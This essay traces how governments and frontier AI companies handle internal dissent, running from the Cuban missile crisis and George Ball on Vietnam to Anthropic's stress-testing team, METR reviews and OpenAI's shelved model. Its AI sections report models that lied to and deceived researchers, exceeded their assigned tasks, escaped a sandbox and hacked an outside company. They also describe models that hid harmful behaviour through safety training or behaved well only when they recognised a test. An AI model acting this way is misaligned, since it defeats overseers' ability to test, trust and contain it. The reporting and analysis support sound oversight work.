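- According to Robert Kennedy's memoir, members split into groups that each wrote a full case for one option, then exchanged papers and criticised one another's work.

The exchange of papers was closer to dialectical inquiry than to devil's advocacy, because each group had to produce a plan it was willing to defend. Kennedy chose a naval blockade, which left him free to bomb later. On 28 October the Soviet Union agreed to remove the missiles. The United States publicly promised not to invade Cuba and privately promised to withdraw its missiles from Turkey.

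Janis made the Bay of Pigs a leading example of groupthink and the missile crisis an example of how to avoid it. The comparison is unusually good for a historical one, since the president, the island and many of the advisers were the same. But by 1962 Kennedy had more experience, and the humiliation of the Bay of Pigs had given him reason to distrust confident planners. He also wasn't being asked to approve a finished operation backed by a powerful agency, as he had been in 1961.

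In 1998 the psychologist Roderick Kramer re-examined the Bay of Pigs decision using records that Janis had not seen, and argued that political calculation explained Kennedy's choice better than conformity did. Kennedy had accused the previous administration of being soft on Castro, and would have looked weak if he had cancelled the invasion it had planned. If Kramer is right, a franker debate might have lowered Kennedy's confidence in the plan without stopping the invasion.

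The procedure explains only part of the peaceful outcome in 1962. Kennedy's recordings of the meetings show him arguing on 27 October for a trade involving the missiles in Turkey, while most of ExComm resisted. He settled the private promise to remove them in a smaller group. The advisers also did not know that the Soviet Union had about 40,000 troops in Cuba, several times the American estimate, or that those troops had short-range nuclear weapons. A week of argument could not supply those facts, but it gave the advisers time to move away from bombing, which most of them had favoured on the first day.

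### George Ball and the label of devil's advocate

George Ball, who succeeded Bowles at the State Department, was the most senior official to argue persistently against the American war in Vietnam. In 1961 he told Kennedy that sending troops could lead to 300,000 fighting there within five years. By the end of 1966, the United States had more than 300,000 troops there.

In October 1964, around the time the Sigma games produced similar warnings, Ball wrote a 67-page memo challenging the assumptions behind American policy. He sent it to the secretaries of state and defence and to McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser. President Johnson first read it the following February, when an aide passed it to him. By then he had decided to begin sustained bombing. Johnson then discussed the memo with Ball and kept inviting him to make his case. On 21 July 1965 Ball argued before the president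 and his senior advisers that the United States could not win and should accept its losses. A week later Johnson announced that he would raise troop numbers from 75,000 to 125,000.

In 1968 James Thomson, an Asia specialist who had worked on Bundy's staff, made the best-known charge about Ball's role. Thomson wrote that colleagues encouraged Ball to act as their house devil's advocate and asked him to speak from time to time. Ball could feel he had fought for what was right, the others could feel they had heard the case for peace, and the escalation continued. By this account, calling a sincere dissenter a devil's advocate made him easy to ignore. In Nemeth's experiments, the same words had less effect when they came from an assigned critic, which suggests how this could happen.

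Ball, however, wrote in his memoirs that Johnson adopted the label "devil's advocate" to protect him, so that if news of his opposition leaked, the White House could say he was only doing a job. Ball was annoyed with later writers who took the label literally, because Johnson and the others in the room knew that he meant what he said.

Vice President Hubert Humphrey's experience supports Ball's version. In February 1965 Humphrey sent Johnson a memo arguing that a wider war would be a political disaster. Nobody called Humphrey a devil's advocate, and Johnson shut him out of discussions on Vietnam for about a year, while Ball, who was called one, stayed in them. The label may have made Ball's objections count for less while allowing him to keep raising them, and it's hard to tell which effect was larger.

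There is a simpler explanation for Ball's failure to change the decision. He argued largely that the war would probably be lost, which some of the people he was trying to persuade already thought quite possible. When Bundy recommended the bombing campaign in February 1965, he put its chance of success at somewhere between 25 and 75 percent and added that "even if it fails, the policy will be worth it". He believed America's allies would think better of the country for having tried. Convincing him that the true figure was 25 percent would therefore not have changed his recommendation.

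In July Ball told Johnson that America's reputation would suffer more if the strongest country in the world failed to defeat a few guerrillas than if it withdrew. This was the objection most relevant to the decision, but it was a judgement about how other governments would react, and Ball had little evidence to settle it.

Leslie Gelb and Richard Betts made a similar argument about the whole war in a 1979 book subtitled *The System Worked*. They held that presidents received realistic and often gloomy advice, and escalated anyway because they thought losing South Vietnam would be worse. Other writers blame the advice. According to a review in War on the Rocks, the historian H. R. McMaster accused Johnson of building an advisory system meant to produce consensus and prevent damaging leaks. The reviewer replied that most presidents underestimate the costs of war and think about elections. McMaster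 also found that the Joint Chiefs hid their real views from Congress. Both explanations could be partly true. Johnson had heard that he might lose, but a system built for consensus may have kept him from hearing a well-developed plan for getting out.

### Multiple advocacy

The political scientist Alexander George proposed a remedy in 1972 that he called multiple advocacy. Instead of appointing one critic, a president would make sure that several officials with different views, each backed by a department or staff, argued for their preferred policies before he decided. George set three conditions:

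- The advocates should be roughly equal in influence, information, expertise and bargaining skill.
- The president, or someone acting for the president, should take part and enforce the rules.
- There should be enough time for real debate.

A "custodian" of the process, usually the national security adviser, would strengthen the weaker side, bring in new advocates when an option had no supporter, and avoid promoting a policy of their own.

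The Vietnam debate of 1965 failed most of these tests. Ball wrote his papers largely alone, while his opponents could call on the staffs of the Defense Department and the military. Bundy, the natural custodian, was himself a leading supporter of the bombing. On 30 June he sent Johnson a paper rejecting Ball's frequent comparison of America's position to that of the French before their defeat in Vietnam in 1954.

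Multiple advocacy avoids the problem of a critic who is only playing a role, because each advocate wants to win. But officials who want to win also make deals, so two departments may accept each other's favourite proposals and bring the leader an agreement that nobody has tested. The procedure is also slow, and leaks become more likely as more people take part. A president who sees dissent mainly as a political danger won't appoint an honest custodian, and George's scheme has no way to force the president to appoint one.

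### Whether groups reduce hawkish bias

Some research tests more directly whether advisers improve decisions about war. Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022) reports on a study by Joshua Kertzer, Marcus Holmes, Brad LeVeck and Carly Wayne. They ran three large experiments on biases that tend to make people more hawkish:

- People think less of a proposal when an adversary makes it.
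- They assume that an adversary meant to cause any harm that results from its actions.
- They take bigger gambles to avoid a loss than to secure a gain.

Participants decided alone, in groups where one member had the final say, or in groups of equals. Groups showed the biases as strongly as individuals did, and neither way of organising them made a significant difference. Diverse groups were about as biased as more uniform ones and slightly more prone to disagree. Kertzer told the Gazette that group discussion was therefore unlikely to make Vladimir Putin take fewer risks if the invasion of Ukraine went worse than he had expected.

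These experiments used hypothetical scenarios, and nobody's career depended on the answer. They still cast serious doubt on the common assumption that a leader who consults more people will be more careful. If everyone in a group has the same bias, discussion gives them no reason to correct it. The groups also had no assigned critic and no procedure for bringing out objections, so the experiments don't show whether either would have helped.

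Which advisers take part also matters. Kertzer (2022) presented a study, written with Jost and two other colleagues, of 2,881 discussions between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. The researchers used machine learning to estimate how hawkish each of the 1,073 participants was. Aggressive choices were more likely the more hawks dominated the discussion, even after the researchers controlled for the president's own views. But presidents choose their advisers and decide whom to invite, so a president already considering force may invite hawks. The analysis can only partly separate the advisers' influence from the president's reasons for consulting them.

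*Decision-Making in U.S. Foreign Policy Crises* (2022) covers every American case in a standard database of international crises. It finds that the structure of the advisory system, leaders' traits and domestic politics affected how severe the violence was, after allowing for factors such as the balance of power. This is evidence that advice changes decisions, but the severity of violence does not show whether leaders' judgement was good.

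### Institutions and miscalculation

The broadest evidence on judgement comes from Jost's *Bureaucracies at War* (2024). Since the Second World War, states have fallen short of their goals in more than half of the international crises they started. To find out why some leaders fall short more often than others, Jost classified how leaders in 152 countries dealt with their diplomats, soldiers and spies between 1946 and 2015. Nearly all the cases fit one of three arrangements.

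| Arrangement | Can officials get information to the leader? | Can they check one another's information? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated | Yes | Yes | India after the late 1990s |
| Siloed | Yes | No | Pakistan in the 1990s |
| Fragmented | Hardly | Hardly | The Soviet Union during much of Khrushchev's rule |

States with integrated institutions were significantly less likely than the others to start crises in which they failed to achieve their main aims. Jost's explanation is that diplomats know more about how far an adversary will go, defence officials know more about military strength, and their different views of the world give them reasons to contest each other's claims. George's work on multiple advocacy did not specify which advocates a leader needs. Jost argues that the foreign and defence ministries should both take part, whoever else the leader includes.

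This may explain why Jost's results seem to favor consultation more than the group experiments do. Participants in an experiment typically read the same scenario, so a group knows little more than each member does and may share the same bias. In a government, officials in one ministry may know something that would change minds in another, and consultation lets them pool that information.

In Jost's comparison of two Chinese crises, Mao Zedong's procedure became worse, which is almost the reverse of Kennedy's story. In the spring of 1962 Mao learned that Chiang Kai-shek, the leader of Taiwan, was preparing to invade the mainland. Mao consulted the military and the Foreign Ministry. According to ChinaTalk, the foreign minister suspected that Chiang was acting without American support, and Chinese diplomats asked the Americans through a channel in Warsaw. A reply that Kennedy had personally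 approved confirmed his suspicion. Mao mobilised troops openly as a deterrent and did not attack.

By 1969 Mao had turned against his own officials, and the Cultural Revolution had wrecked the ministries that might have advised him. That March he ordered an ambush of Soviet troops on the border, believing that a show of force would make the Soviet Union back down. Instead, the Soviet Union escalated, opening another front in the west by August and making veiled nuclear threats by the autumn. Jost found no indication in the available Soviet records that the Soviets had been planning to attack before the ambush, so Mao seems to have created the danger he feared.

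According to Jost, officials under such a leader try to find out what the leader thinks and look for evidence that confirms it. If they can't, they write something so bland that it will be safe whatever happens. A leader who knows this could in theory discount everything they report, but people enjoy agreement and don't discount it enough. A devil's advocate in such a system would face the same pressure as everyone else.

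Leaders often choose these arrangements knowingly. Well-informed officials can embarrass a leader, campaign against a policy or even organise a coup, so the arrangement that gives the best information is also the most dangerous politically. Leaders who fear their officials and care mostly about domestic affairs tend to exclude them. Jost thinks Johnson did this. Johnson had an ambitious domestic programme to protect and distrusted the bureaucracy, so he made many decisions on Vietnam at small Tuesday lunches and sidelined the National Security Council. If that is right, the advice in 1965 was weak partly because Johnson wanted to keep control.

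Nearly two in five of the leaders in Jost's data changed their institutions enough to move from one type to another. Most of them did so years after taking office, and more than a third did so more than once. A leader's personality alone therefore cannot explain which type of institution they run, and a challenge mechanism can disappear under the same leader who set it up.

The main difficulty is that nobody assigned these institutions at random. A leader who fears a coup may start a reckless crisis because of that fear, and would perhaps have done so with any advisory system. Jost's statistical controls and case studies reduce this problem but don't remove it. Mastro (2025), in *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, objects that officials, too, often had incomplete information and interpreted it in different ways, though the case studies can give the impression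 that they had the right answer and leaders failed to hear it. Mastro adds that leaders may misread even accurate intelligence because it conflicts with what they already believe. Institutions can bring an objection to a leader, but its effect still depends on whether the leader started out 60 percent confident or 98 percent.

### Britain after the Iraq inquiry

Britain has tried to make challenge a routine part of decisions to use force. In 2016 Sir John Chilcot's inquiry reported on the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to *Iraq inquiry chair Sir John Chilcot calls on senior civil servants* (Foster, 2016), the report criticised the former prime minister, Tony Blair, for sidelining his cabinet in favour of a small circle of advisers, and found that departments had failed to share information or weigh the risks properly. That November Chilcot urged senior officials to find the courage to challenge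 ministers, and said formal meetings create "a duty to challenge" that informal ones lack.

The UK Ministry of Defence led the effort to learn from the report. In January 2018 it published *The Good Operation*, a handbook for officials who plan military operations. It combines a "Chilcot checklist" with the ministry's guide to "reasonable challenge", meaning constructive questioning that staff should offer and their superiors should welcome. The checklist has ten headings, from the purpose of an operation to its evaluation. Its questions cover the risks of acting and of doing nothing, and whether anyone outside has challenged the planners' assumptions.

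A checklist takes little effort and makes challenge everybody's duty, so nobody has to play the critic. But the planners answer the questions themselves, and they can answer yes to all of them after only a very gentle challenge. The question about outside challenge would be more useful if planners also had to say who the challenger was, what the challenger said and what they changed as a result.

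The government's other answer was the National Security Council, a committee of senior ministers that meets with military and intelligence chiefs. *Lessons still to be learned from the Chilcot Inquiry* (2017), a report by the House of Commons Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee (PACAC), had devoted a section to the culture of challenge. In its reply, published by PACAC (2018), the government called it "inconceivable" that Britain could now make a premeditated decision to commit combat troops without a full discussion in the council. It said ministers would have written legal advice, formal minutes and papers that every relevant department had tested.

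Those arrangements would have made the decisions of 2003 harder to take informally, but they don't guarantee good judgement. The council discussed Britain's 2011 intervention in Libya, yet in 2016 the Commons Foreign Affairs Committee concluded that British strategy there had rested on mistaken assumptions and an incomplete understanding of the evidence.

When a British minister orders spending that the department's top civil servant considers improper or poor value, the civil servant can demand the order in writing. As a stronger safeguard, the Better Government Initiative, a group of retired senior officials, proposed extending this system to cases where ministers ignore the rules of cabinet government. It also wanted officials to be able to inform parliament. Sir Jeremy Heywood, the head of the civil service, rejected giving them that right, according to Foster.

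The checklist does not stop a minister from listening politely to a reasonable challenge and carrying on, as Johnson did with Ball, without anyone outside knowing. The proposed written order would have created a record and made the minister personally answerable for overriding the objection. It might also have made ministers wary of candid officials and pushed serious discussion back into private conversations, the problem Jost describes.

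The third edition of the UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) became evidence in the public inquiry into the Covid-19 pandemic. In 2024 the inquiry found that groupthink had weakened Britain's preparations, and it recommended regular use of red teams from outside government.

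## Testing AI companies' belief that they can race safely

The chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all said that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, as Benton (2026) recalls in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*. Their companies still compete to build the most advanced AI. All three have internal reviewers and have let outsiders examine some of their work. But a reviewer can spend months examining a model or a safety argument without asking whether the company should be racing at all.

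### The argument for staying at the frontier

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has called its work on frontier AI a calculated bet. It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than developers who care less about safety. Anthropic also says that researchers need the most capable models to study how such models go wrong, and that a leading company has more influence over laws and industry practice. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI similarly said it had to work at the cutting edge of AI to influence how the technology affects society. It also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before it did.

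OpenAI still argues that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). A company that left the race would also give up much of its influence, while its rivals kept their engineers, chips and customers. A fair test of the decision to race therefore has to consider the dangers of leaving.

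People can accept this argument without thinking the race is safe. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Someone who thinks this and stays at Anthropic may believe only that the outcome will be better with the company in the race than without it.

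The belief that racing is safer than withdrawing is harder to change than the belief that racing is safe. Suppose a company's leaders put the chance of avoiding catastrophe at 70 percent if they keep racing and 60 percent if they withdraw. They would keep racing despite expecting a 30 percent chance of catastrophe. A critic who persuaded them that racing had only a 62 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe would make them less confident without changing their decision, but one who persuaded them that withdrawing had a 75 percent chance would give them a reason to withdraw. George Ball had the same difficulty in 1965 with McGeorge Bundy, who thought bombing North Vietnam was worthwhile even if it failed.

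The second figure might be higher than companies assume, because a company's withdrawal could slow rivals who are racing partly against it, or make an agreement easier, though it might do neither. The companies' views of one another also deserve some suspicion. According to *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), each American company claims that only it would deploy advanced AI morally. At most one of them can be right, just as two armies cannot both have a 70 percent chance of winning. Several companies could still be more careful than the least careful one, which may be enough to justify staying in the race.

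### Five claims within the safe-race belief

Someone who thinks a company can race and still avoid catastrophe usually relies on five claims:

1. The company can stay ahead of less careful rivals.
2. Its lead will buy time, which it will spend on safety.
3. It would notice danger before a catastrophe.
4. It would then stop, or slow down enough.
5. Rivals would not undo the gain by carrying on.

The plan depends on all five claims being true, though each may sound likely on its own. Someone who gives each claim a 90 percent chance, assuming the ones before it are true, should give the whole plan a 59 percent chance (0.9⁵).

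| Chance of each claim, given the ones before | Chance that all five are true |
|---|---|
| 80 percent | 33 percent |
| 90 percent | 59 percent |
| 95 percent | 77 percent |
| 98 percent | 90 percent |

The remaining 41 percent is the chance that at least one claim is false, not the chance of catastrophe. The race could still end well if alignment turns out to be easy or governments step in. Splitting a plan into steps can also make it look worse than it is, since a critic can lower the overall probability by adding more steps. A company that had noticed a danger and had months to spare might be almost certain to stop. But the claims can also make one another less likely. Stopping uses up the lead, and a company organised around staying ahead will find it hard to give that up. A leader who is very sure of the first claim therefore has some reason to be less sure of the fourth.

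### A premortem on the plan

Suppose a company's own staff hold a premortem on the plan. They imagine it is 2030 and the company raced carefully but has lost control of one of its AI systems. People doing premortems tend to blame outside causes, so every failure in this table includes a mistake by the company.

| Claim | What went wrong | What would have revealed it early |
|---|---|---|
| We can stay ahead | The company measured its lead on familiar benchmarks, and a rival automated its own research first | The rival did equally well on new tasks that neither company had seen |
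| A lead buys time for safety | Leaders used every spare month to train a larger model | The safety teams' share of computing power stayed flat as the lead grew |
| We would notice danger | The AI behaved well whenever it recognised a test | Staff found incidents in daily use that the tests had not predicted |
| We would then stop | Each warning came with a good reason to continue, and the company redefined the limit it had set | The company changed a threshold when a model was close to it |
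| Rivals would not undo the gain | The company stopped alone, without finding out what its rivals needed in order to stop too | Rivals matched its results within months and made no similar promise |

The value of a lead depends on how fast everyone is moving. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. METR also guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

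If a rival is six months behind at the old pace and both companies now move twice as fast, the rival closes the gap in three months, or in two if they move three times as fast. Three months might be enough if safety research has also doubled in speed. But METR's estimate covers tasks with clear measures of success, and much of safety research consists of working out what to measure.

There are already signs of trouble with the third and fourth claims. Benton mentions that hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that Anthropic's models manipulated people on the internet. The companies did notice, which supports the third claim, but only after their AI systems had acted against outsiders. If an AI did something irreversible, noticing afterwards would be too late.

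Anthropic also rewrote two of its danger thresholds in 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people planning an attack, but now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic says its models may significantly help people planning an attack but do not meet the new threshold.

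The new wording may well be better, since "significantly help" is so vague that a good search engine might qualify. But a company that wanted to avoid stopping would make the same kind of change. To tell which reason was behind it, an outsider would need to know when Anthropic drafted the new wording, what its staff knew about the models at the time, and whether it added safeguards at the old threshold anyway.

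Supporters of racing would be right to ask for Klein's double-barreled premortem, which also imagines that the company withdrew in 2026 and it went badly. Its researchers might have joined a less careful rival, or governments might have lost their best-informed adviser on AI risk. Early signs would include staff moving to competitors and safety measures disappearing from the next models. If rivals slowed down, the main argument for staying in the race would look weaker.

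### Anthropic's internal critics

Anthropic has had an Alignment Stress-Testing team since January 2024. Hubinger set it up to attack the company's alignment techniques and evaluations, and to show by experiment how they could fail. In its first big project, the team trained models to hide harmful behaviour and found that standard safety training did not remove it. This was stronger dissent than a memo, because the team could show doubters a model in which safety training had missed a hidden fault.

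Later that year the team gained a formal role in company decisions. Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, required an internal review (Hubinger, 2024, *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*). The chief executive and another executive, the responsible scaling officer, made the final decision. The team could therefore write that a safety argument had failed, but it had no vote on whether to proceed.

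The best public example of the Stress-Testing team's work is its review of a risk report, a company's written argument that the risks of its models are acceptable. Anthropic (2025) argued in a pilot report that two of its models posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful action the AI takes on its own that contributes to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report together with separate reviews by the Stress-Testing team and METR. It showed both teams all the text it had removed from the public version and asked them to comment on whether removing it was appropriate. Anthropic did not accept every criticism, but it said that it largely agreed with both reviews and listed some possible improvements in an appendix.

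Readers can compare the argument, two sets of objections and the authors' response. Few devil's-advocate offices in intelligence services have published this much. The exchange produced a better argument, but it is harder to see whether it changed what Anthropic did with the models.

Hubinger, writing as evhub on the forum LessWrong, said that one of the team's core responsibilities was to find anything Anthropic might be getting wrong about safety, and he invited the public to send suggestions. He added that people could reply that Anthropic should just shut down, but he had heard this before, "so it's not very useful to me."

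That was a reasonable thing to say when asking for new ideas. An objection that somebody always makes carries little information, like a warning from a reviewer who warns in every case. But hearing an objection is different from answering it. A team member who came to believe that Anthropic should stop would need a new argument, while a colleague who thought it should continue would not.

Hubinger, who founded the team of critics, has since been promoted to lead alignment science, the work the team was created to criticise. This gives the critics a senior ally who takes their concerns seriously, but it may also make it awkward for them to report that his programme isn't working.

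By August 2026 Anthropic's reports were much longer. The section of its *Risk Report* (2026) on misalignment in high-stakes settings makes eight main claims, including that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely and that the company has considered enough kinds of threat. The claims are numbered, so a critic can say exactly which one fails. The report also lists ways its conclusions could be wrong, for example if models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

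Anthropic also included Claude's review of the assessment. A model can find gaps in reasoning and has no career to protect. But if Anthropic's models had the hidden faults that the assessment is meant to detect, Claude's review would be of little use in finding them.

### What METR may see and publish

METR's reviews show that an outsider can accept a company's conclusion and still reject its argument. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found that the evidence wasn't enough to establish it. Part of that evidence was a survey of how staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and its questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had neglected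 the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before fully automating it.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the original report. Later evidence, including METR's own tests, persuaded it that the model could not do the research in question. METR expected its review to lead Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines the two had discussed. The model had already been on the market for weeks when the review ended, so the outcome could not affect the decision to release it.

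METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) was milder. It found that another report on the same model presented its evidence clearly on the whole, though parts needed more analysis. Readers learn more from the severe review because METR does not always object.

The terms of access changed a great deal in the autumn of 2026. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* with access only to the company's internal report. Anthropic could remove any part of the review or veto it altogether. It removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But a reader who sees only the reviews a company allows cannot know whether it has blocked others. A promise to announce any veto would solve most of this problem.

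By then Anthropic had already agreed to a closer arrangement. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six people received company hardware, office space and almost the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic gave up any right to veto publication of the team's risk analysis.

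METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and conducted about fifteen interviews. Anthropic kept the right to remove non-public information, but METR could disclose any removals and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. That is a good reason if the race is dangerous, but the public then has to trust METR's judgement of evidence that METR says had several plausible interpretations.

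The extra access still led to a disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

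Both phrases are defensible descriptions of 1.97, but they leave different impressions. When an estimate is this uncertain, a company can honestly say that it has not crossed a threshold and still have almost an even chance of being wrong. Anthropic could avoid this by defining the threshold in terms of probability, for example by taking precautions once there is a 20 percent chance that the factor exceeds two. An outside reviewer would then have a specific probability to dispute.

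Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, may also ask for an outside review. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) notes that the trust did not ask for one of the August report and recommends that it do so next time. The trust's role matters because someone other than the executives who sign the report could choose the reviewer.

### Reviews at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

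OpenAI's internal check is its Safety Advisory Group. Under the Preparedness Framework, a policy for severe risks that OpenAI revised in April 2025, the group reviews a model's capabilities and safeguards and advises the company's leaders, who may reject its advice. A safety committee of the board can delay a release. The policy also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed and say publicly that it is relaxing them. OpenAI's safety requirements therefore depend partly on what its rivals do, which makes the fourth claim of the safe-race belief depend on the fifth.

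In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed moving the review earlier. It calls for structured safety documents before a company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. OpenAI's distant goal is for these to become safety cases, the detailed arguments about risk that aviation and nuclear power use. A review before training could prevent dangers that a review before release would miss, since an AI can act inside the company long before customers use it. The proposal's effect will depend on whether anyone can declare a safety case inadequate besides the people who wrote it.

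Google DeepMind also relies on internal councils. Under its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches one of the company's danger thresholds may go on general release only after a corporate body finds the safety case adequate. That body can block a release, but its members work for the company.

Outsiders have examined Google too. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that assessed the risk that AI agents inside these companies could start running without permission. Asking four competitors the same questions can reveal weaknesses that any one of them might think normal.

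| Critic | What it may see | What it may publish | What it may block | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Stress-Testing team | Full risk reports and internal evidence | Reviews that Anthropic agrees to release | Nothing; executives decide | Safety methods and arguments |
| METR, in its lighter October review | The internal risk report | A review that Anthropic could veto | Nothing | A safety argument |
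| METR's team inside Anthropic | Almost as much as Anthropic's risk assessors | Its conclusions, without some confidential evidence | Nothing | A safety argument and the pace of research |
| OpenAI's advisory group and board committee | Test results and planned safeguards | OpenAI decides | The committee can delay a release | Models and safeguards |
| Google DeepMind's review bodies | Test results and safety cases | Google decides | A general release | Models and safety cases |

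METR's estimate of how quickly Anthropic is improving its models comes closest to testing the decision to race, because it bears on how much time a lead would provide. But Anthropic had not asked METR to judge whether the company should keep improving its models at that pace.

### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The company had planned to launch it in October. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model had ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. It was supposed to be much better than its predecessor at working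 without human help.

This is good evidence for the third and fourth claims. The tests found a fault, and leaders gave up a product in a competitive market because of it. Many of the challenge mechanisms in government never changed a decision as clearly. Giving up the product was also OpenAI's second such step within six weeks. Heath's (2026) *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* reports that the company paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the Hugging Face incident and early signs that another model might be dangerously good at hacking.

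OpenAI stopped one release, however, and stayed in the race. Its customers already had a strong model, GPT-6 Astra, which it had launched at the start of September, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A short delay to fix a fault may be what a careful company should do, but it shows little about whether OpenAI would stop for a year if it could not find a fix and a rival was about to overtake it.

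A company can still use a model it decides not to sell. Anthropic claims in its August risk report that catastrophic harm from customers' use of its models is unlikely compared with harm from use inside the company. If the same is true at OpenAI, the most important question about GPT-6.1 Astra is what the company's staff did with it after September.

The faults that stopped this model were visible, too. An AI that deceives testers clumsily will fail, but one that recognises a test and behaves well may pass. Retraining a model until it passes may remove the bad behaviour or only the signs of it. OpenAI could help outsiders judge which had happened by publishing the passing score before the tests. They could then check whether GPT-6.2 Astra had met the same standard its predecessor missed, and repeat the tests with new questions.

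The journalist Jasper Jackson thought scrapping the model looked like a good call, but argued in Transformer that OpenAI should not have been the one to make it. Someone who trusts OpenAI's current leaders can still agree, since their successors could lower the standard.

OpenAI seems to doubt that one company can hold back for long. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that at a staff meeting in September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a voluntary pause that rival companies would join. The company later proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. At each limit, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate, starting with people's ability to monitor the model. The proposal doesn't specify the exact limit or how a company would pass the check.

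Anthropic's position is similar. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September. Two months later, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported METR's finding that the company was moving twice as fast as the year before. Amodei may want everyone to slow down but expect no benefit from slowing down alone. That would be consistent, but he would also be conceding that the fifth claim is false for now.

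### Two resignations

Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, where he helped train new models. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, and he accused them of gambling with people's lives by racing towards AI that improves itself. According to Stanciuc, Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure on it, though he did not call it fake. He said that researchers see the dangers but continue because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.

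In his reply, Hubinger, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own view, agreed with Coxon that people at the company sincerely believe AI could kill everyone. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and was "not clearly on track to." He has chosen to stay at Anthropic, but his view comes close to denying that it can race safely.

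On 11 September Benton explained why he had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks earlier. He thinks competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, because falling behind would hurt it too much. OpenAI can answer that it paused training and testing of its strongest models to improve safety and security, and lost ground to competitors as a result, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*. The pause and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra show that a company will sometimes make sacrifices for caution, but it can do so and still underinvest in safety overall. An anonymous survey asking safety staff what work they had dropped for lack of time or computing power would test Benton's claim more directly.

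Resigning may attract more attention than years of internal objections. Within three days of Coxon's announcement, the press was reporting Altman's remarks about a pause, and Benton says the resignation led him to explain his own departure sooner than planned. But OpenAI had begun to slow its training three weeks before Coxon left, and the hacking incidents had already alarmed people, so it is difficult to say how much the resignation added.

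### Whether a company can pay its own critics

In October, Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, wrote to the researchers at these companies and urged those who truly prioritise safety to leave. He granted that they have real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he thinks safety work is not slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

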